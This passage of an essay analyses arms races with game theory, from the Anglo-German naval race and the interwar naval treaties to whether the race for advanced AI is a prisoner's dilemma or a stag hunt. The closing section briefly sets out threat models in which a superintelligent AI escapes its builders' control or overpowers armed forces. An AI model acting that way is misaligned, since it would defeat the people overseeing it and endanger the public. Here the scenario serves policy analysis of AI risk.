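Acharya and Ramsay treat the endless chain of beliefs as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions of one another. It would be odd to explain a particular arms race by the tenth belief in the chain. Their result is better read as a warning that a thorough intelligence report on what the rival wants can leave out the rival's doubts about everyone else's reasoning.

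### Racing to find out who can last

Game theorists had given much less attention to the hawkish view than to the spiral model or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kydd (2000) modeled it in *Arms races and arms control*. In this model, a race requires both a real conflict of interest and doubt about whether at least one side can sustain higher military spending.

In a hypothetical example, A and B dispute something worth 10. B will concede at most 3 if it can afford a long race, and 7 if it can't. B says it can, but it would say so either way, and A thinks the chances are even. A can settle at once for 3, which B would concede in either case. If A instead races for a year, it spends 1 but learns whether B can afford a long race. A therefore chooses to race, because it expects to gain (7 + 3)/2 − 1 = 4.

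A proposal to limit arms at the start of the race would fail, because it would stop A from learning how much B can spend. Yet A does not want the weapons for their own sake, and would have settled immediately if it could have seen B's accounts. Dulles's 1955 memorandum on the Soviet economy fits this pattern well. In such a race, an apparent deadlock can disappear once one side's limits become clear.

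Kydd reached two conclusions that critics of arms control had long argued for. The first is that agreements are hard to reach when a dispute involves the kind of uncertainty that could lead to war. The second is that arms races, though they happen in tense times, don't necessarily make war more likely and may make it less likely by showing who is stronger. In the example, if A had been unable to race, it might have demanded 7 at once and fought whenever B refused.

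The second conclusion seems the weaker guide to policy. A state that discovers it is losing the race learns about relative power, but it may decide to fight while it still has a chance.

### Asking the two sides

One could also ask leaders what they want. Plous (1985) received questionnaire replies from 32 senators but none from the Politburo, so *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* used stand-ins for the Soviet political elite and added a review of both countries' political declarations.

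Plous concluded that the arms race was less like a prisoner's dilemma than what he called a perceptual dilemma. Each side likes mutual disarmament best but thinks that the other would most like to be the only one armed. With the usual numbers, the game looks like this to A, whose payoff comes first:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

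B believes the same about A, so both arm. Each then sees the other arm, as it had predicted, although the real game is a stag hunt. Each would probably also insist on strict inspection, while believing that only the other needed it.

Stated preferences are easy to fake, both in surveys and in public declarations. A senator who wanted American superiority would lose nothing by ticking the box for mutual disarmament. The senators who replied may also have cared more about disarmament than the 68 who did not, and answers from stand-ins don't establish what the Politburo preferred.

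The objection is weaker against the other half of the finding, the belief that the rival wants an advantage. Governments act on such beliefs, and American leaders probably would not have spent so much on nuclear weapons if they had privately thought that Moscow wanted only to disarm. Still, a senator who wanted more weapons had a motive to describe the Soviet Union as aggressive.

Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, returned to whether the superpowers faced a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual one. Australian members of parliament, business people, soldiers and peace activists who answered questions about the superpowers did not always share his view, and more often described a prisoner's dilemma. Their answers are evidence of how the race looked to outsiders, who often thought both superpowers were aggressive, but they don't settle what either superpower wanted.

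Behaviour offers a better test than a questionnaire. A second paper by Plous, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), reports an experiment in which some people played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. Keeping to the status quo led to continued competition in both games, but disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma. One would expect this, since an initiative can correct a false belief but can't remove a real temptation.

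This test gives mixed results for the Cold War. The United States did not match Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, but Gorbachev did match the American withdrawals of 1991.

### Evidence that separates fear from ambition

The most direct test is to offer the rival an arms limit, and agreement is usually more informative than refusal. A government that accepts close inspection of the weapons it would need for an attack gives up something an ambitious government would want to keep. Refusal is harder to interpret, because the government may have deadlock preferences, but it may also be holding out for better terms, hiding a weakness from inspectors, or waiting to see whether its rival can afford to continue the arms race.

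Changing the offer helps to narrow down why a state refused. If it turns down equal limits but accepts a treaty that preserves its lead, it was bargaining or wanted to keep that lead. If it also turns down terms that favour it, with inspections designed to protect its secrets, deadlock becomes a much better explanation. Governments seldom test a rival this thoroughly, because each generous offer weakens their own bargaining position.

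A state's willingness to give up something important can show that it is fearful or contented, if an ambitious state would not have made the same concession. The lack of a concession proves little, since a fearful state may not dare to make one.

Concessions from a state that is running out of money are harder to interpret. Such a state has good reason to stop racing whatever its long-term aims, and it might start again when it recovers. This makes it harder to treat Gorbachev's withdrawals as proof that Soviet aims had changed.

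The kind of weapons a state buys can also show whether it is afraid or ambitious. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is less severe when others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state that only wants to be safe can then buy defensive weapons, so others have good reason to suspect a state that insists on offensive ones.

In practice the test often fails because the same weapon, such as a tank, can be used to invade or to counter-attack. Where attacking first is a great advantage, even a frightened state will want offensive weapons. The most informative purchases are probably those that go well beyond what defence would require, such as a large fleet of landing craft in a country with no distant allies to protect. Even then, an analyst has to know what the government thought it was defending.

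Internal documents are the closest thing to a record of how a government ranked the outcomes, because officials writing to one another have less reason to mislead the rival. A cabinet paper that calls an equal limit worse than a race is strong evidence of deadlock, especially if it was written before anyone knew how the talks would end. But officials also write to win arguments and budgets, and an admiral's memorandum may not reflect what the finance minister wanted. The most sensitive papers often stay closed for decades, so they are far more useful to historians than to negotiators.

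Military writing needs particularly careful reading because armed forces plan for wars that their governments don't intend to start. The political scientists Lebow and Stein describe how some American analysts treated the Soviet journal *Military Thought* almost as scripture. Soviet officers used it to discuss how they might use force in different situations, and Western readers misread many of these discussions as proof of a plan to attack.

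## What do the naval races before 1914 and between the wars show?

Historians can now read much of what ministers, admirals and diplomats wrote to one another during the naval races before 1914 and between the wars. In several cases these papers show whether officials preferred a limit to a race before they knew how the talks would end. Officials in the same government often disagreed about this, so which game a country was playing could depend on who was in charge.

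### Tirpitz's fleet and the scare of 1909

Germany's Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled that to 38. The admiral behind both laws, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. Bönker (2015) writes in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* that the fleet was meant to have a fighting chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and to press Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power.

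Mutual restraint would have left Britain far ahead, and Tirpitz wanted to end that lead. He therefore had reason to prefer a race to a limit, at least while Germany seemed to be gaining ground. This is a deadlock ranking, though fear also played a part. Tirpitz saw the fleet as protection against a hostile Britain, and by 1909 many Germans feared a sudden British attack.

British governments wanted to keep a clear naval lead as cheaply as possible. They preferred a limit that preserved their lead, but would rather race than accept an equal limit.

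In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four. It made every older battleship outdated, including Britain's large stock, and so gave Germany a chance to compete from a more equal start. A German law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and another in 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years.

Britain had meanwhile been slowing down. The previous government had planned four large ships a year, but the Liberals, who took office in December 1905, ordered three, three and then two in successive years. They offered to drop one of these if the Hague peace conference of 1907 agreed on limits. Germany refused to discuss limits there and then sped up its own building. A stag hunt player that trusted Britain should have slowed down as well, so this is the best early evidence that Germany's leaders did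 not have stag hunt preferences. It is not conclusive, because Britain still had a large lead and had just launched the most powerful battleship in the world, so German admirals may not have seen much restraint in its smaller orders.

In January 1909 Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (Britain's navy minister), warned the prime minister that Germany was secretly building ahead of schedule. He thought it would probably have 21 dreadnoughts, the new type of battleship, by the spring of 1912. Germany had placed some contracts early, but it had only nine dreadnoughts by that spring. Britain had by then ordered eight in a single year and introduced new taxes that helped pay for them.

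The 1909 naval scare shows that a false report can speed up an arms race, but it did not start the Anglo-German one. British ministers overestimated how fast Germany was building, but they were right that Tirpitz intended the fleet for use against Britain.

### The price of a limit in 1912

In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore a settlement. Germany was about to pass another navy law, which would add three battleships to its programme. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg was willing to slow the building, but in return he wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany was drawn into a war it had not started. Britain would promise only not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany.

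The difference mattered because a neutral Britain would have left France and Russia to face Germany alone. British diplomats also doubted that Germany would ever admit to having started a war. Ranking the three possible results from 3 (best) to 1 (worst) gives the following:

| Result | Bethmann | British cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Naval limit with a neutrality pledge | 3 | 1 |
| Continued race | 2 | 2 |
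| Naval limit without a pledge | 1 | 3 |

Each side preferred some naval limit to racing, but neither limit was better than the race for both, so the talks ended as they would have in a deadlock. Bethmann's lowest ranking is the least certain, because he wanted to reduce shipbuilding anyway and might have accepted a weaker promise if he had been free to choose.

He was not free to choose. According to Bönker, Tirpitz could in effect veto any agreement, and the talks had no chance of success. Emperor Wilhelm II consistently took Tirpitz's side. The German treasury also wanted to spend less on the navy, and its head, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 rather than accept the increase. Germany therefore had at least two rankings of the possible outcomes, and its policy followed the ranking held by Tirpitz and Wilhelm, who least wanted a limit.

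*Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane mission, tests the political theorist Hans Morgenthau's claim that a political settlement must come before disarmament. It finds that the two countries never seriously attempted a full disarmament treaty, although statesmen on both sides wanted some kind of arms control. Each government wanted the other to give up its main bargaining counter first. The German government, in line with Morgenthau's claim, wanted a political understanding before any naval limit, but the British government believed that no understanding would last while Germany kept building.

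### Churchill's building holiday

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who had become First Lord of the Admiralty the previous October, told Parliament that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany as long as Germany kept to its existing programme. Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added, and would build fewer if Germany did. If Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, for example, Britain would drop five.

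Germany could not improve its position against this rule by adding ships:

| German ships added | Germany | Britain | British ships per German ship | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 1.60 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 18 | 1.64 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 1.69 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 26 | 1.73 | 11 |

Battleships took two or three years to build, so Britain could respond before a new German ship was ready to fight. Tirpitz could no longer hope to arm while Britain did not (T), and had to choose between restraint and a more expensive race in which Germany fell further behind.

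Churchill repeated his offer of a "naval holiday" in March and October 1913. The naval historian Maurer (2014) describes the German response. In 1912 the emperor had sent Churchill a polite message that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In 1913 Bethmann told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that no formal proposal had arrived, while German diplomats privately asked Britain to stop mentioning the idea. In February 1914 Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee that Germany would reject a formal proposal too. That month the emperor wrote to Bethmann that he wanted the whole subject of limits "rolled up and put away for good".

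These refusals are strong evidence of deadlock, because the terms were not bad for Germany. In the October version, Britain would have dropped four ships and saved £12 million over three years, while Germany would have dropped two and saved £6 million. Germany would have kept a slightly better ratio than if both had built. A government that cared only about its naval position relative to Britain, or only about money, should have been interested.

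Maurer's account suggests several reasons why German leaders objected to a naval holiday. Tirpitz feared that it would encourage opponents of naval spending in the Reichstag, where the Social Democrats had become the largest party in 1912. A pause could also have put shipyard workers out of work. The emperor regarded any foreign say in the size of his fleet as an insult. None of these objections depended on what Britain built, so British reassurance could not have resolved them.

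Germany may also have been waiting for Britain to tire of the race. Matching every German ship with two British ones cost Britain twice as much, and Churchill's critics at home complained that repeating a rejected offer encouraged Germany to think Britain wanted to give up. Waiting would have been a reasonable gamble in 1908 but was a poor one by 1913, because Britain had shown that it could raise the money and Germany was struggling to.

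It is less clear how sincere Churchill's offer was. Bönker regards the holiday as pure propaganda, whereas Maurer thinks Churchill was serious. There is evidence for both views. Churchill prepared an agenda for talks with Tirpitz in 1914 that included limits on the size of ships, fewer ships concentrated in home waters, and mutual inspections to reduce spying. But he also told his colleagues that he did not expect agreement and that he faced great difficulties over naval spending. A German refusal would help him with Liberals who thought the race was wasteful. This domestic motive does not show that he would have broken a deal, since a sincere offer can also be useful if it is refused.

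### Dilemma, deadlock or defeat

After 1912 the race slowed, and Tirpitz told the budget committee in February 1913 that he could accept the 16 to 10 ratio. *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914* (Maurer 1992) argues that the race slowed because it had come to resemble a prisoner's dilemma. On this account, decision makers in both countries had concluded that they gained from matching each other's restraint, and Churchill controlled the competition with a modified form of tit for tat.

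This is hard to reconcile with German leaders' refusal even to discuss a holiday. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, also stresses that the two sides' aims were incompatible, because Britain wanted to remove the German naval threat and Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet. Both accounts can be right if German leaders distinguished between an unspoken limit and a signed one. An unspoken limit saved money and left Tirpitz's navy laws intact, whereas a treaty would have saved the same money but given foreigners and the Reichstag leverage over the fleet. Tirpitz could therefore have preferred an unspoken limit to a race, and a race to a treaty.

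Some direct evidence suggests that Tirpitz was responding to Churchill's rule. In the spring of 1914 the emperor wanted still more battleships, and Tirpitz opposed this because it would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. A player in a prisoner's dilemma who expects retaliation holds back in the same way. But Tirpitz still wanted to compete with Britain. He was also asking for an extra 150–200 million marks to make the existing fleet readier for war, which Bethmann refused him.

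The remaining explanation is that Germany had lost the race. By Maurer's count, Britain launched 29 large modern ships between 1908 and 1912, and Germany launched 17. Germany's naval budget nearly doubled over the period, while Britain's rose by a little over 40%. By Bönker's figures, Britain entered the war with 45 such ships built or under construction, and Germany with 26. Germany found it hard to raise new taxes, and a growing number of critics wanted the money to go to the army instead. Bönker argues that the outcome was settled almost as soon as the open race began.

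Defeat in the race best explains when Germany slowed down. The deadlock reading best explains why it refused a treaty, and the prisoner's dilemma describes how Churchill discouraged it from speeding up again. The ratio itself was hardly the obstacle to a treaty. For 26 German ships, Tirpitz's original goal implied 39 British ones and Churchill's ratio implied about 42. The two men disagreed much more about what the German fleet was for.

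Van Evera (1985), in *Why Cooperation Failed in 1914*, argues that 1914 was not a deadlock, but he ranks the outcomes of the July crisis, not those of the naval race. He thinks the dominant groups in the German government most wanted Russia and its allies to let Austria destroy Serbia. Their second choice was a continental war against France and Russia, their third was a return to the peace before the crisis, and their last was a world war that included Britain. All the powers preferred the old peace to a world war, Germany only narrowly, so the game was not deadlock. A government could easily hold this ranking and still prefer a naval race to a naval limit.

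Germany's fleet may have helped produce the fatal mistake in the crisis, the belief that Britain might stay out. In February 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, said that Germany had not built its fleet in vain, because Britain would now think hard before protecting France. Van Evera cites this as an example of the belief that strength intimidates opponents, one of six misperceptions he blames for the war. He argues that such beliefs also made tit for tat unworkable, because governments expected concessions to invite aggression and threats to produce concessions.

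He includes these expectations in the payoffs, which makes his account of 1914 fuller but can hide a stag hunt player that armed only because of a mistaken belief.

### Washington, 1922

After the First World War the main naval powers were Britain, the United States and Japan. The United States had authorised 16 new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in 1916, and Japan planned a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. By 1921 Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. Many members of Congress, which had to pay for the American ships, wanted to stop building them.

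When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping 66 ships, some of them unfinished: 30 American, 19 British and 17 Japanese. The treaty signed in February 1922 fixed capital ship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also barred the signatories from beginning new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

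Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%, because its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be one and a half times as strong as the defender's. In Fearon's terms, they put *m*, the advantage an attacker needs, at 1.5. At 10 to 7 the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, but at 10 to 6 it would be 1.67 times as strong.

The treaty addressed this by making attack harder. It barred the United States from further fortifying the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from further fortifying Hong Kong, while Japan accepted similar limits on its outlying islands. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, an American fleet would arrive far from repairs and fuel and would need a larger advantage to win. Freezing the bases raised *m*, so Japan could feel safe with fewer ships.

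The Americans knew that Japan would accept this. Herbert Yardley's US codebreaking bureau had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. According to the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, the decoded messages showed that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were seeking. On 28 November, Tokyo telegraphed its delegates to try for 10 to 7, then for 10 to 6.5, and if necessary to accept 10 to 6 in return for a freeze on Pacific bases.

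That telegram is unusually good evidence of how Japan ranked its options because it predates the agreement. It shows that the Japanese government preferred a 60% limit with frozen bases to no agreement. Hughes could hold out for 10 to 6 because he knew it would not wreck the talks. Codebreaking therefore settled which limit the two countries would choose, but not whether either would keep to it. It also helped the treaty's opponents in Japan after Yardley published the story in 1931. His book sold widely there and gave them proof that the Americans had read Japan's secret telegrams.

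The navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who headed the Japanese delegation, explained in a message home that December why he preferred an unequal limit to a race that Japan would lose. He argued that Japan could not fight the United States without money, and that only the United States could lend it enough. His chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), insisted on 70% and regarded the treaty as a disaster, but the minister overruled him.

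Britain accepted naval equality with the United States only ten years after refusing anything like equality with Germany. It had expected to stay ahead of Germany, so it preferred a race to an equal limit. The United States was richer and an unlikely enemy, and Britain would probably have fallen behind in a race against it. A leading power may therefore stop preferring a race when its rival can outspend it.

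The conference also settled political questions, which the Haldane mission had failed to do. A treaty among the United States, Britain, Japan and France replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, and the signatories of a wider treaty promised to respect China's independence. This fits Morgenthau's argument, although the governments reached the political and naval agreements alongside each other.

### Counting battleships, building cruisers

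The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide. Each was about 200 metres long and spent years in one of a small number of shipyards, where naval attachés, journalists and passers-by could see it. Parliaments approved the money in public. Commercial yearbooks such as *The Naval Annual* listed the world's warships, and Maurer takes his figures from the 1914 edition. Scrapping a battleship was also hard to fake.

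The damage from undetected cheating (S) was therefore small. A state that saw a rival lay down an extra battleship would have two or three years to respond.

Governments could count each other's ships more easily than they could measure them. Japan's heavy cruisers of the late 1920s exceeded their permitted weight, and in the 1930s Germany told Britain that the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, when it actually displaced over 41,000. Openness also depended on governments being willing to allow it. Japan built the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever, behind screens, and the United States did not learn its true size until late in the Second World War.

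The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Navies soon began building cruisers up to the maximum size. The treaty allowed this, just as SALT later allowed the superpowers to add warheads. Japan and Britain built quickly, while Congress paid for few American cruisers until 1929. American restraint is hard to explain if all three governments had prisoner's dilemma preferences. Congress seems to have cared more about saving money than about what the others were building, which is closer to the game called harmony.

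A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits to cruisers. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States wanted a lower total and the freedom to build larger ships with 8-inch guns. Neither expected to fight the other, so the quarrel came more from the two navies' different needs than from fear.

### London and the escalator clause

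The three powers signed a treaty in London in April 1930 that allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and also limited lighter cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan again wanted 70% and got slightly less overall, but it got equality in submarines. The United States also agreed to delay some of its heavy cruisers so that Japan would stay above 70% in that class for several years.

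France and Italy refused to accept the new limits. If France built many more cruisers, Britain might have to choose between its security in Europe and its promises to the United States and Japan. The negotiators therefore added an "escalator clause", which let a member exceed its limits if it thought a non-member's building threatened its security. It had to tell the other members first, and they could then increase their own limits in proportion.

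The clause raised S for a member that feared an outsider, and so made the treaty easier to sign, because the member no longer had to stay within its limits while the outsider built. But it also let one outsider raise every member's totals. If France's cruisers led Britain to build 10% more, the United States and Japan could each build 10% more too, although neither was worried about France. The clause could preserve the treaty through a small increase, but it could not stop a race if an outsider was determined to keep building.

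British codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the conference. In the opening weeks, the Japanese naval authorities told the delegates to stand firm on their demands. Near the end, the delegation told the foreign minister it was willing to compromise. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the compromise over the objections of Katō Kanji, who by then headed the naval general staff.

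### How Japan came to prefer the race

Opponents of the London treaty accused Hamaguchi of usurping the emperor's authority over the armed forces. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the next year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931 without the cabinet's approval, and in May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister. Over the next two years the navy minister forced out many of the senior officers who had supported the treaties.

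Japan's preferences changed with its decision-makers. Katō Tomosaburō had preferred a 60% limit to a race, but his successors preferred a race, which made Japan a deadlock player with respect to the existing treaties. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London.

In 1934 Japan proposed that the leading navies share a common maximum, which would have made it equal to the United States and Britain. The Americans refused because they had to divide their fleet between two oceans, and an equal Japan would have dominated the western Pacific. Japan's rejection of the old ratio could therefore have been a bid for better terms. But in October 1934, during the talks, the Japanese naval staff asked for designs for what became the *Yamato*. They hoped the battleship would be too large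 for the Americans to match with ships that could pass through the Panama Canal. This suggests that many in the navy wanted no limits, whatever the ratio, although Japan was never offered an equal treaty that would have tested this.

American shipbuilding changed as well as domestic politics. For most of the 1920s the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so Japan's real position was better than 60%. In March 1934 Congress authorised a navy up to the full treaty limits. This made the treaty less attractive even to a Japanese officer whose preferences had not changed since 1922. But leaving it was worse for Japan's relative strength, because the United States would then be free to build beyond the limits. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength to 30% by 1944. The minister who signed in 1922 had foreseen that Japan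 could not win such a race.

In June 1935, Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35% of British tonnage, and more in submarines. Germany had a very small navy under the peace terms of 1919 and would have needed years to reach 35%, so the limit barely constrained Hitler while he was catching up. He renounced it in April 1939. His signature was therefore poor evidence that Germany preferred a limit to a race, even though 35% was well below the 67% Tirpitz had wanted.

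### Labels written after the event

An analyst who follows Wagner's advice to think of deadlock first may apply that label to every failed negotiation. In the naval cases, the analyst can check whether the label fits, because much of the evidence about preferences can be dated.

| Label | Evidence | Does it predate the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| German leaders as deadlock players, 1912–14 | Refusals by Tirpitz and the emperor, even of formal talks | Yes, for the terms Britain offered |
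| Prisoner's dilemma, 1912–14 | Tirpitz's acceptance of 16 to 10; slower building | Partly; the slower building is also what the label explains |
| Japan as willing to limit, 1921 | Instructions of 28 November | Yes |
| Japan as a deadlock player, 1934–36 | Demand for equality; plans for the *Yamato* | Yes, but the demand might have been bargaining |

Of these labels, the prisoner's dilemma for 1912–14 has the weakest support. The main evidence that Germany valued mutual restraint is that it limited its own building, but a lack of money would have produced much the same programme. Tirpitz's objection to more ships in 1914 is better evidence, because it shows that he expected Britain to respond.

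Downs and colleagues reduce the danger of hindsight by starting from states' preferences, then asking when unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining or formal negotiation can slow a race. In its race with Germany, Britain tried unilateral restraint with the smaller programmes of 1906–08, tacit bargaining with Churchill's two-for-one rule, and formal negotiation with the Haldane mission. Only the two-for-one rule seems to have had much effect. This roughly fits their approach if Germany was a deadlock player, because such a player does not want a treaty but may still stop building if more ships would gain it nothing.

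Hindsight also affects how Downs and colleagues choose their cases. They draw their examples from arms races that did not end in war and cite Huntington's list, which dates the Anglo-German race to 1898–1912. Britain and Germany went to war two years later. The closing date is defensible, since naval building had slowed and Bönker also denies that the race caused the decision for war. Downs and colleagues also note that later work cast serious doubt on a study that had closely linked arms races to war. But the same list ends the race between Japan and the United States in 1922. A reader who knew only these dates would think restraint or negotiation had ended both races peacefully, and would miss the second race that began when Japan left the treaties.

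## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem?

Many people who write about advanced AI argue that a country has to race whatever its rival does. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a country a few months behind might stay behind for good, so either side would be strongly tempted to break out of a treaty. Hunter Ash made a related argument in 2026. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but with AI as powerful as its critics fear, Ash wrote, "Making it and “firing” it are the same action". A country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes both writers and disagrees with them.

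A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The commentary concludes that it is rational for each side to ignore the danger, because everyone shares the danger but only the winner gets the prize.

These arguments conflate two claims. The first is that a country should race if its rival is racing (P > S). This holds in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and few people in this debate dispute it. The second is that a country should race even if it is sure its rival will hold back (T > R), and only this claim makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. The fear that a rival will win the race supports only the first claim, because a rival that has really stopped won't win.

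*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information can increase it too. This is consistent with the stag hunt, where it helps to know what the rival is doing, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is keeping to a limit makes restraint safer, but learning that it is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners, so an inspector who reported both might do some harm.

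### RAND's model

The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the problem to four quantities. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit, *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war between great powers.

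Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3.

| Payoff | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (both baseline) | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| T (accelerates alone) | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | 66 | 56 |
| P (both accelerate) | (A + B)/2 − *c* | 50 | 40 |
| S (baseline alone) | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* | 34 | 24 |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 16. If *c* is 10, this gain exceeds the cost and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, it does not, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

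(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

and a coordination game if *c* is larger.

The trust threshold in the coordination game is the gain from accelerating alone divided by *c*. At *c* = 20 it is 16/20, so a country must be 80% sure that its rival will hold back. The threshold falls to 50% when *c* is 32 and to 10% when *c* is 160. So, as with the penalty on lone arming, a danger just large enough to end the prisoner's dilemma changes little in practice. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that the two countries would need ways to verify each other's actions and a shared understanding of the risks.

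Deadlock cannot occur in this model because mutual restraint is worth exactly *c* more than mutual acceleration, and *c* is assumed to be positive. A negative *c* would mean that uncontrolled AGI was good for both countries, a possibility dismissed as implausible in an appendix.

*c* could also be negative for a more ordinary reason. In the model, AGI arrives whatever the countries do, and neither gains from having it sooner. But a government that thought the danger was small might want the medicines and economic growth from AGI several years earlier. If earlier arrival added 15 to each country's payoff and the danger subtracted 10, *c* would be −5. Each country would then get 65 from mutual acceleration and 60 from mutual restraint, so the game would be deadlock.

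A lead can produce deadlock for one side even if *c* is positive. Suppose one country would have a 70% chance of winning if both accelerated, but only 50% under a limit that held both to the same level. If *c* is 10, racing is worth 66 to that country and the limit is worth 60. Abraham and colleagues leave unequal payoffs for later work. So their report gives good reasons to think the race could be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but no evidence against deadlock.

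### If a pause means that nobody builds it

Restraint means developing AGI more carefully in RAND's model, whereas in the LessWrong post it means that neither side builds superintelligence. This mutual pause has a payoff of 0.

If at least one side builds it, there is a probability *q* that the winner loses control and both sides get D, a catastrophe. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one does, it wins. The payoffs are:

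- R = 0
- T = (1 − *q*)W + *q*D
- P = (1 − *q*)(W + L)/2 + *q*D
- S = (1 − *q*)L + *q*D

A country that expects its rival to pause should race only if T is above 0. Since D is negative, that means (1 − *q*)W > *q*|D|, or W > *q*(W + |D|). The prisoner's dilemma therefore turns into a stag hunt when *q* reaches

W / (W + |D|).

The post mostly assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. An equal race is then worth nothing before the danger is counted, so any danger makes it worse than a pause. The post acknowledges in a footnote that deadlock becomes possible if losing is less bad than that. If, for example, W = 10, L = −4 and D = −90, an equal race is worth 3 − 93*q*, which is above 0 when *q* is less than about 3%. The game becomes a stag hunt when *q* exceeds 10/(10 + 90), or 10%.

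| Risk of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 0 | 2.1 | −4.9 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 5.0 | 0 | −1.7 | −8.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10.0 | 0 | −15.6 | −21.2 | Stag hunt |

Two governments that agree on everything else could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, depending on how dangerous they think AI is.

Ash wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In this model, that is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The post describes treating catastrophe as nine times as bad as conservative, which puts the crossover at 10%, and treating it as 99 times as bad as plausible, which puts it at 1%. One commenter objected that someone who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning far more highly. The answer depends on this ratio, and it is hard to see how an outsider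 could measure it for a head of government. The post relies on statements by the heads of AI companies, two of whom have put the risk at 10% or more, but they are still building AI and don't decide for the United States or China.

The post also correctly points out that L does not appear in the crossover formula, so the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But this makes the fear sound less important than it is. At a 20% risk with L = −4, a country will pause only if it is at least 36% sure that its rival will too. With L = −100, it needs to be 81% sure. The game is still a stag hunt, but Ash's worry about losing makes restraint much harder to achieve.

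### Reasons to race that are also reasons to stop

Advocates of racing usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race is too dangerous to be worth entering.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because if the rival's spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack. The second danger is loss of control. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. A decisive advantage also requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control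 the result. Finally, the few people in charge of a controllable superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country, so winning the race might end democracy in the United States.

A country has to survive all three dangers to win. Even with an 80% chance of surviving each, it would survive all three only about half the time. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

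The payoff table they print is confusing, however.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
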